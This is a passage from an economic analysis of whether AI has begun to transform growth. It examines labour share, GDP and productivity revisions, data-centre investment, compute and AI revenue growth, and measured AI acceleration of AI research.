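The drop of 0.8 points between the first two quarters is larger than the yearly change Nordhaus found after 2000. One quarter is weak evidence, because these figures fluctuate and statisticians revise them. Employees' share is also far above what the theory predicts for a computational era. Even if it fell by a point every year, it would take about 30 years to reach 20 percent, the level at which growth takes off in Nordhaus's simulation.

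Market power can lower the labour share without any change in technology. Suppose a firm has costs of $100, including $65 in wages, and charges $105. Workers receive 62 percent of the revenue. If its competitors disappear and it raises the price to $115, workers receive 57 percent, although the firm uses the same people and machines. The extra $10 is profit, which counts as capital income in the accounts. A markup increase of this size would change the labour share as much as ten years of the trend Nordhaus measured.

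A loss of bargaining power among workers can have the same effect. Daily Sabah attributes much of the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of well-paid factory jobs abroad, and mentions automation as a more recent cause. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, told the Wall Street Journal that workers mainly lack the leverage to push up their wages, Common Dreams reports. Both explanations fit the timing better than AI does, since most of the fall came before AI was widely used. AI may also have contributed in the past year or two.

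Part of the rise in capital's share may not involve businesses. Nordhaus warned that capital income in the national accounts includes the estimated rent on owner-occupied homes, mineral royalties, and some income that is really pay for work. He thought his figures were probably an upper limit on the true change.

The capital share before depreciation can also rise because computers lose value much faster than buildings. A firm that replaces a warehouse with computers of the same value needs more capital income to earn the same return after depreciation, so the share would rise even if the owners were no better off. Computing would have caused the rise, but the rise would not mean that machines were replacing workers.

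If machines were starting to reproduce with less and less human work, capital's network-adjusted share should be rising in the electronics supply chain, but it is flat or falling slightly. Self-reproducing machinery therefore probably does not explain the rise in the national capital share. This evidence does not rule out ordinary automation in offices, shops or other industries that produce no machines.

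### Whether the accounts could miss a sudden transition

All of these figures describe the past, so people who expect AI to transform the economy abruptly may doubt that the accounts would show any warning. Nordhaus's tests don't answer this objection well, because his model assumes that machines replace workers gradually. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share levels off at about a third while machines take over nearly every task. If machines then learned to do the remaining tasks within a few years, growth would jump without any earlier trend to signal it.

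The objection is a good reason not to use the tracker as a forecast, because the tracker provides little information about a sudden change. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a gradual transition is under way, that a sudden one will come in the 2030s, and that none will come this century. Suppose also that neutral readings for output and productivity have a 20 percent chance of appearing in the first case and a 60 percent chance in each of the others. Seeing such readings would lower that person's probability of a gradual transition from 33 to 14 percent. The other two possibilities would each rise to 43 percent and remain equally likely.

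The accounts are much more useful for judging whether a new era has already begun. Explosive growth would be obvious within a year, so they can rule it out now, but they can't rule out an early stage in which the fast-growing part of the economy is still small.

Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, also said at the launch that society should not rely on "lagging indicators" of AI's effects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore publishes monthly payroll data as well, which show that since the release of ChatGPT, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen noticeably in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in less exposed ones. The difference shrinks with age and eventually disappears. Because 22- to 25-year-olds account for only 7.0 percent of employment in the lab's payroll sample, even a large change in their employment could barely change national totals.

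Real interest rates are the tracker's main forward-looking indicator, since they depend partly on what savers and investors expect. The network-adjusted share for electronics might also move before total output does. Before machines could start to multiply without human labour, they would have to replace people in the industries that make them. This would change how those industries divide their income, even while the industries were still a small part of the economy.

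## What output and productivity statistics show since 2023

American output growth has sped up since the Stanford lab took its July readings, from an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 4.3 percent in the third. This was the fastest pace in three years, and Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes it mainly to consumer spending and AI-related investment. An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted all year. Output rose 1.1 percent in the third quarter itself, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

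Quarters like this are not rare. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. During the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, output grew about 5 percent a year, compared with a norm of about 3 percent, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

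Output per hour outside farming rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If the extra 0.7 of a percentage point lasted thirty years, an hour's work would produce 23 percent more than on the old trend. But this acceleration is less than half that of 1995 to 2004, and confirming it would take about 28 years by the earlier formula, with yearly deviations of 1.5 points.

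A growth mode concerns the world economy, which has not sped up. The IMF expects it to grow more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. Faster American growth would change this only slightly, because the United States produces 15 percent of world output measured at local price levels, or 25 percent at market exchange rates. If it kept growing at 4.3 percent instead of the 2.3 percent that the IMF projected for 2026, world growth would rise from 3.1 percent to about 3.5 percent, its average since 1961.

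### The Federal Reserve staff paper

Federal Reserve Board economists Nick Carollo, Leland Crane, Daniel Garcia Molina and Joseph Nichols found that AI had large effects on investment and some prices, and small effects on jobs and productivity. They did most of the analysis for their paper in June 2026.

Investment in data centre buildings and the chips inside them has risen sharply, and will probably rise further as work intensifies on projects that companies have announced. Firms that produce AI models have grown so fast that they account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Yet most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

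Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, taken at about the same time, in which 69 percent of businesses reported using AI.

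The share of working time spent using AI is a better guide to its effect on output than the share of workers who use it. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, but for just under 6 percent of working hours, according to Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish report on an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The report puts AI's contribution to productivity growth so far at roughly 0.25 to 0.5 of a percentage point. A simple calculation gives a similar result: if AI made 6 percent of hours 20 percent more productive, output per hour would be 1.2 percent higher in total, or 0.4 points a year over the three years since the release of ChatGPT. The Anthropic Institute's model assumes that AI is used for much less, 1.4 percent of human work in mid-2026, which would make the total gain under 0.3 percent.

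Even these sums may be too high. Some estimates assume that people use all the time they save productively, as The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found that measured gains lagged behind what they perceived. The gains also seemed to come more from innovation and stronger demand than from lower costs. A firm that wins customers from a competitor becomes more productive, but the competitor may become less productive, and total output may not change.

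Prices have moved more clearly than productivity. Carollo and colleagues report higher prices for software as well as for memory chips and other data-centre inputs. Together these increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation. Demand for electricity and copper has also risen, and in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record, according to AP. One would expect this from a technology that so far adds more to demand than to supply. Carollo and colleagues think higher productivity could eventually hold inflation down.

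They consider the effects on employment small and mixed, except for some early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, likewise said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. Layoffs across the economy were little changed in September, at 1.6 million.

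The timing of the productivity pickup supports Carollo and colleagues' view that most of it has causes older than generative AI. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the start of the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when hardly any firm could have changed how it worked, so something else started the pickup. AI may since have become the main cause as the earlier ones faded, and Carollo and colleagues expect its effects to be large and persistent eventually.

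### How fast productivity grew in 2025

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. Statisticians had just revised the year's job gains down from 584,000 to 181,000, while running estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 percent, so firms seemed to be producing much more with hardly any more workers (Fortune, 2026).

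Later data confirmed the weak job growth. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS 2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in six successive quarters, which raised measured productivity. But the estimate of 3.7 percent output growth in the fourth quarter was far too high. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put that quarter's growth at an annual rate of 0.5 percent, and Brown's November chart shows 0.2 percent. One quarter of growth at 0.5 percent instead of 3.7 percent leaves output about 0.8 percent lower at the end of the year.

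The rival figure of 1.9 percent came from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which was published in January, before the revision to hours, and covered the year to the third quarter of 2025. In March the bureau put growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent, slightly above Brynjolfsson's estimate. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, took the upward revision as a sign that AI's gains were reaching the national figures. The next revision lowered the 2.8 percent to 2.5 and put average productivity in 2025 2.1 percent above its 2024 average, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Comparing annual averages is steadier because the result doesn't depend on a single quarter at either end.

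Revisions continued in 2026. Quartz (2026) reported a cut to first-quarter productivity growth in June, and in November the bureau raised its second-quarter figure.

| American growth | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, fourth quarter of 2025 (annual rate) | 3.7% | 0.5%, then 0.2% |
| Productivity, year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Productivity, first quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 0.8% | 0.3% |
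| Productivity, second quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| GDP, third quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The labour share has also been revised. News reports had given the second-quarter figure as 52.8 or 52.9 percent, but the bureau called its third-quarter reading of 53.0 percent the lowest on record, so it must have raised the second-quarter figure. The next estimate of third-quarter GDP is due on December 23. *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026) calls recognising structural changes as they happen one of the most fundamental challenges facing policymakers.

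A third estimate measures a different quantity, total factor productivity adjusted for the business cycle. Economists at the San Francisco Fed try to isolate improvements in technology and efficiency by removing the effects of hours, capital, workers' skills and the business cycle, the economics writer Matthew Klein explains. For example, if a factory runs its machines for two shifts instead of one, its output rises without any better technology, and the adjustment removes that rise. The adjusted measure grew 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent, CSIS reports.

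Both numbers can be right, since labour productivity also rises when people have more equipment or work harder. The adjusted figure is evidence against a burst of new technology. But nobody directly measures how hard people and machines are working. Near-zero growth would also be strange even without AI, because American total factor productivity grew about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, so some of the shortfall is probably error.

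CSIS attributes the productivity pickup to earlier labour hoarding. If a firm has work for 90 people in 2021 but keeps 100 because it expects customers to return, and ten later leave without being replaced, output per worker rises 11 percent with no new technology. The national figures are consistent with this explanation, since output has grown at roughly its 2013–19 pace while hours have grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than they did then. The figures are also consistent with technology replacing labour, although CSIS objects that capital growth slowed too, which would be odd during a wave of investment in such technology.

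Comparing industries is a better way to separate the two explanations. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021. CSIS tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on hours after 2022 or where productivity accelerated through 2024.

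This is good evidence that AI did not cause the pickup up to 2024, but it has little bearing on 2025 and 2026, when AI systems could do far more. Labor hoarding also becomes a worse explanation each year, because a firm can shed its surplus workers only once. Output in the non-farm business sector grew at a 3.7 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026 while hours barely rose, almost five years after the hoarding that CSIS describes ended.

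Since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, which is close to AI, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector is too small to raise economy-wide productivity much by itself.

### Building data centres and using AI

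Much of AI's visible contribution to growth still comes from construction and equipment. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4 percent annual rate and software investment at 9.6 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

GDP includes only what a country produces itself, so these numbers overstate what the boom adds. Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion. The Chinese financial journalist 牛 (2026) reports in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* that net exports took 3.21 percentage points off third-quarter growth, and notes that many of the chips come from Asia and many of the servers from Asia and Mexico.

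Imported data-centre equipment neither raises nor lowers GDP when it arrives, because subtracting imports only cancels a purchase that the investment figure already includes. News reports often mislead by describing these imports as a drag on growth. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found that spending on AI and other information technology gave demand an outsized boost in the first three quarters of 2025, but contributed less to GDP growth once they subtracted the imported hardware.

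Other effects of the boom are harder to measure. Rainey reports that home building shrank at a 3.3 percent rate as data centres displaced it, so some of the new construction replaced other construction. On the other hand, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute points out that hopes for AI have raised share prices, and shareholders spend more when they feel richer. High-income households drove much of the recent growth in spending, and an AI-led fall in share prices was under way by late November. Growth from this kind of spending depends on what investors expect from AI, whether or not workers have become more productive.

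Building data centres also raises productivity less than output, because construction adds to hours worked as well as to output. The gain in output per hour has to come later, from using the finished buildings. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that, at current prices and rates of use, services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment did. The effect depends on who buys the services. If a bank pays $1 million for AI services, the data centre's contribution to GDP rises and the bank's falls by the same amount, because statisticians subtract what a firm buys from other firms. Total GDP rises only if the bank then sells more, or if workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

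Some spending on computers only replaces worn-out chips. At the depreciation rate of 31.5 percent a year that Growiec and colleagues use, a company with $100 billion of computers has to spend $31.5 billion a year to keep its stock the same. The domestic part of that spending counts towards GDP every year, although the company gains no capacity. Output after depreciation would be a better measure of whether an economy with many chips was becoming richer.

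### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson responds to disappointment with the gains from AI by pointing to steam engines and computers. Neither raised measured productivity at first, because firms had to restructure their work, train people and develop new ways of doing business. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarises this theory, the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it climbs.

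The dip occurs because statisticians don't count the new methods a firm develops as output, even though they are a valuable asset, much like a new machine. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the firm moves five of them to redesigning how it works. It now produces 95 units, so measured productivity falls 5 percent. When the five return to their old jobs and the firm produces 110 units, measured productivity rises 16 percent from its low point, although the true gain is 10 percent.

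In general,

measured productivity = (1 − u) × true productivity,

where u is the share of what people really produce that goes into unrecorded investment. Growth figures are wrong only while u is changing. If u rises from 2 to 5 percent over three years, measured growth is about one point a year too low. If u then stays at 5 percent, measured growth is correct again, and when u falls back, measured growth is too high.

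Such an error could easily hide a change as large as the recent American pickup, but it could not hide explosive growth for long. If true growth were 20 percent a year and measured growth were 2 percent, u would have to rise from zero to 15 percent in the first year, 28 percent in the second and 39 percent in the third. Unmeasured reorganisation would then make up about two-fifths of everything people produced.

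Brynjolfsson argued in February that the economy was moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase". Without a date for that shift, any result would fit the theory, because low productivity could be assigned to the investment phase and high productivity to the harvest. If the harvest began in 2025, productivity growth should since have held up or risen. Instead, it fell from 2.5 percent over the year to the last quarter of 2025 to 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The figures since February therefore have not supported his claim, but they do not refute it either, since he says a trend takes several quarters to confirm and the latest quarter's 3.6 percent annual rate was strong.

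The J-curve explanation would be in serious doubt if productivity growth fell back to about 1.5 percent for several years after firms had stopped putting more effort into reorganisation. It would also fail if companies that reorganised early gained no lead over those that waited. CSIS's comparison of industries is a rough version of this second test, but it ends in 2024, when, according to Brynjolfsson, firms were still investing. Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 will provide a much better test.

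CSIS raises another objection to comparing today with the early years of the personal computer. Hours worked were still rising between 1987 and 1995, while firms learned to use their new machines, but they have been falling in the recent data. This weakens the historical comparison that makes the J-curve theory attractive, though it does not contradict the theory, which does not concern total hours.

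The Decoder raises a different doubt, that the growth Brynjolfsson cites may have come from building AI infrastructure. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in the same month that most studies of the whole economy had found limited evidence of a significant AI effect. She added that it might be too soon to see one, according to CNA's *Fed must dig deep on AI impact to make right rate calls*.

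### What GDP misses

GDP values goods and services at their market price, so a free chatbot's answer adds nothing directly, however useful it is. AI can lower GDP while making people better off. If someone who once paid a lawyer $300 for a letter now writes it with a free chatbot and keeps the money, GDP falls by $300 unless the lawyer finds another client.

Changes in quality make output hard to measure even when people pay for a product. To measure real growth, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If spending on software rises 10 percent and its price rises 5 percent, real output has risen 4.8 percent. But if the price rose only because the software now does more, real output has risen by the full 10 percent. Carollo and colleagues think new AI features may explain part of the recent increase in software prices. The choice of index affects published growth figures. When the government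 raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new figures for software prices, The Rio Times reports.

Adding up incomes instead of production gives nearly the same growth for the quarter, 4.4 percent. Comparing the two totals can reveal missing receipts or double counting, but not the value of free services, which produce no income, or errors in the prices, which affect both totals.

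Unrecorded benefits can hide a higher growth rate only if they keep growing. Suppose American output per person is $90,000 and officially grows 2 percent a year, but true growth is 3 percent. In the first year, the unrecorded benefits would have to be worth about $900 per person, or $75 a month, and many people might well value AI that highly. After ten years, they would have to be worth about $11,000 per person a year. Unrecorded benefits could therefore hide a one-percentage-point acceleration for a few years, and perhaps for a decade if AI kept improving.

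A rise to 20 percent growth would be much harder to miss. If measured growth stayed at 3 percent, after five years the uncounted output would be about 15 percent larger than all the output included in GDP. People would have to be getting more from free services and unrecorded improvements than from all their housing, food, medical care and other purchases together.

Statisticians also missed much growth in earlier periods, so mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if they now miss more than they did. If official figures had missed nothing before and now missed 0.7 percentage points a year, the size of De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, world growth in 2026 would be 3.8 percent, still well within the range of the industrial era.

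## The compute industry: how fast it grows and whether it reproduces itself

In Hanson's model, a new growth mode expands at its eventual rate from the start, long before total output speeds up. He thinks farming fits this pattern. The number of people living on domesticated plants and animals seems to have grown at a steady rate for several thousand years before farming made up most of world output. If a computational era has begun in this way, the industry that makes and runs AI chips is the most likely place to find it.

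### How a small sector could take over

Suppose a sector produces 1 percent of output and grows 50 percent a year, while the rest of the economy grows 3 percent. At first, the sector adds half a percentage point to the economy's growth, which is its share of output multiplied by its growth rate.

| Years from the start | Sector's share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.5% |
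| 4 | 4% | 5% |
| 8 | 17% | 11% |
| 12 | 48% | 26% |
| 16 | 81% | 41% |

Total growth stays below 4 percent for the first two years, which would be indistinguishable from an ordinary fluctuation. It reaches 5 percent after about four years, and the sector exceeds half of output soon after year twelve.

The example assumes that the sector's prices stay level with other prices. A sector's weight in the economy depends on what people spend on it:

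share of spending = price × quantity / total spending.

If the sector's products became 31 percent cheaper every year relative to everything else, its share would stay at 1 percent even as their quantity grew by 50 percent a year, and the sector would keep adding half a percentage point to growth. The example also assumes that the rest of the economy keeps growing at 3 percent. If the sector expanded by drawing workers, electricity and savings away from other industries, it would add less.

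Computing has already grown at this pace for decades. Growiec and colleagues put the growth of general-purpose computing capacity after 1980 at 58 percent a year, or nearly a hundredfold every ten years. If prices had held steady, a sector that began with 1 percent of output in 1980 and grew that fast would have produced half of all output by 1991. Yet by Nordhaus's figures, computers were still less than 1 percent of American private capital in 2012. Prices fell so fast that buyers got vastly more computing without spending a larger share of their budgets on it. Rapid growth in the number of chips is therefore weak evidence of a new growth mode unless spending on them also rises.

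### Chips, agents and electricity

Quantities are now growing faster than they did in those decades. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its newest generation, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

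The total stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of the year, companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were operating, because chips take months to get from the seller to a working data centre.

The capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, has grown faster still, rising 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The agent estimate also accounts for memory and how quickly chips exchange data, which both affect how many agents a chip can serve. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents running at once on the leading models. The upper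 figure is about the size of the American labour force, but an agent is not yet equivalent to a worker. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

These figures leave it unclear which growth rate would be the new mode's "later rate". Hanson had the same difficulty with science, where journals doubled in number every 15 years, important discoveries every 20, and American engineers every 10. In computing, chip sales double in nine months and agent capacity has doubled in under six. Both doubling times are much longer than the weeks that Hanson's fitted model gives for the next mode, though an economy that doubled every nine months would still grow 150 percent a year.

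Electricity use has grown a little more slowly than computing because newer chips do more with each unit of electricity. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, while the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year. In January 2026, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July they were drawing tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to New York State.

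Growth at a single company can exaggerate growth in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing, and together they used 15 to 20 percent of what was running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they had 20 percent and grew a third faster than the industry, they would have about 80 percent after five years. After that they could grow only about as fast as the industry. The size of the largest data centre can also mislead, because companies can break records by concentrating chips in one place. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

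### Spending on AI

Spending has grown more slowly than the quantity of computing, but still very fast. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collect data on capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Investment ($ billion) | Change from previous year | Compared with American GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
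| 2022 | 155 | – | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 150 | −3% | – |
| 2024 | 226 | +51% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | +69% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | +98% | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | +44% | 3.4% |

Wachter and Wachter compiled these figures in May 2026, and their forecast for that year already looks low. Their total includes $180 billion for Alphabet, which now expects to spend about $205 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The 2027 estimate is less reliable because no company had given formal guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter inferred it from supply contracts, leases and financing plans.

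The early figures include much spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so investment in AI must have grown faster than the totals. Some of the spending pays for imports, so comparing it with GDP shows only its scale.

Customer spending on AI is a better measure of whether AI is becoming a larger part of the economy. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total tripled in 2024, from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion, and grew more than fourfold in 2025, to $30 billion. It then grew 3.5-fold in less than eight months, reaching $105 billion by August 2026.

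The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable because, for sales through cloud platforms, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its share. Growth may have slowed during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again.

Despite this growth, AI revenue is still tiny compared with the world economy. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for all generative AI, less than 0.2 percent of gross world product. They calculate that if the leading companies kept tripling their revenue every year, that revenue would match today's world economy in about six years, though they don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Such a trend would show up in world growth much sooner. If AI companies had a thousandth of world output and tripled their sales each year, while everything else grew 3 percent, world growth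 would be 4.7 percent after two years and 16 percent after four. Real growth would be lower if AI services partly replaced other things people buy. Even so, by about 2030 either AI revenue growth will have slowed sharply or world growth will have risen visibly.

You and Bye give good reasons to expect a slowdown. Revenue jumped when coding agents became good enough for regular work in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue jumped similarly after ChatGPT's release, growing more than tenfold in 2023, but it only tripled in 2024. Growth that comes from more people adopting the same technology ends when nearly everyone who wants it has it. Growth could continue if each improvement in AI opened up new uses that then had to spread, but nobody knows how many such improvements lie ahead.

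### Whether AI spending differs from earlier computing

So far, spending on AI has followed a different pattern from earlier spending on computers. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which lowers the cost of a given amount of computing by about 23 percent. Buyers have more than doubled their computing purchases each year, so their total spending has risen by well over half annually. In 2026, scarcity even raised the hourly price of renting a chip by about 30 percent.

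Users have seen much larger price cuts, because better programs need less computing for the same result. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Customers have responded by using far more AI and moving to more demanding tasks. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal.

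AI is therefore taking a rising share of spending, as people who expect explosive growth would predict. But this covers only three years, and firms' spending on information technology also surged in the late 1990s before they cut back. Customers spend less than 0.2 percent of world output on generative AI. Even if that grew tenfold, it would still be smaller than many ordinary industries.

### Whether the industry pays for its own growth

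A compute industry that reproduced itself would pay for new chips with what its existing chips earned. You and Bye describe such a loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing, which makes AI better. This loop exists, but money from other businesses still pays for much of the industry's growth.

A rough calculation shows that generative AI's revenue, even if companies reinvested every dollar, would not keep the five companies' existing stock of equipment from shrinking. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies' capital was worth $620 billion before the boom and loses 25 percent of its value a year. Adding each year's investment and subtracting depreciation gives about $900 billion at the end of 2025. Replacing what wore out in 2026 would then cost about $225 billion, more than the annual revenue of the whole generative AI market. The equipment also earns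 money from advertising and ordinary cloud services, so the companies are not necessarily losing money on it.

According to *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that investment by the five companies would exceed the cash from all their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

Anthropic comes closer to covering its costs from revenue. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, or about $16 billion a quarter. Revenue therefore seems to cover the computing bill, although it includes the cloud platforms' share and the company has other costs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that a shortage of finance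 is unlikely to be the first thing that slows the leading laboratories.

The size of the world economy is a firmer limit. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. If it grew another 70 percent a year, it would reach $14 trillion in five years, roughly a tenth of world output. Once the leading laboratories have taken up the computing that others now use, they could keep up their fourfold growth only if investment more than doubled every year, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The stock of chips could still grow for several years after investment levelled off, because companies would be adding more chips than wore out.

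### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI could loosen some of these limits by speeding up its own improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when monitoring a model's training, but in 35 percent when launching a training run and 25 percent when writing code to run finished models.

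Researchers are using these agents much more. In mid-August they got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a later figure of 5.7 agent days per researcher per day, eleven times the starting level. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that such usage doubles about every month.

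These figures measure how much work agents do, but research might still advance only slightly faster. If agents instantly completed 46 percent of the work in a research project, people would still have to do the other 54 percent, so the project could finish at most 1.85 times as fast. Checking the agents' work also takes time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over, and those choices may have changed as the models improved.

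OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's people and, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing. If the first answer is accurate, a team with agents is as productive as a team two-thirds larger without them, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

How fast models improve is a more direct test. OpenAI's models have improved by an average of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17 percent higher, but the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods. Researchers said people had supplied most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models, GPT-6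 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an AI agent.

The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes the evidence, which included interviews with 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed human work. The laboratory's index of progress, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before.

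That is an increase of about 30 percent, but it was not statistically significant. The result is consistent with no speed-up, but also with a useful one. At a 30 percent faster pace, a year's advances would take a little over nine months. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities, Mathur reports. His statement covers three newer models as well as Argon, so it does not necessarily contradict the October report. But he seems to have offered no measurement, and he was describing his own company's products. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company was "pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement, while its co-founder Sergey Brin thought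 it was starting on that path, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. The October measurements are better evidence for the period up to September. If Kavukcuoglu is right, the next measurements should show a clear acceleration.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is speeding up the company's work, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor. Hindustan Times reports that most of the researchers the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed in 2026 expected self-improvement to emerge within three to twelve months.

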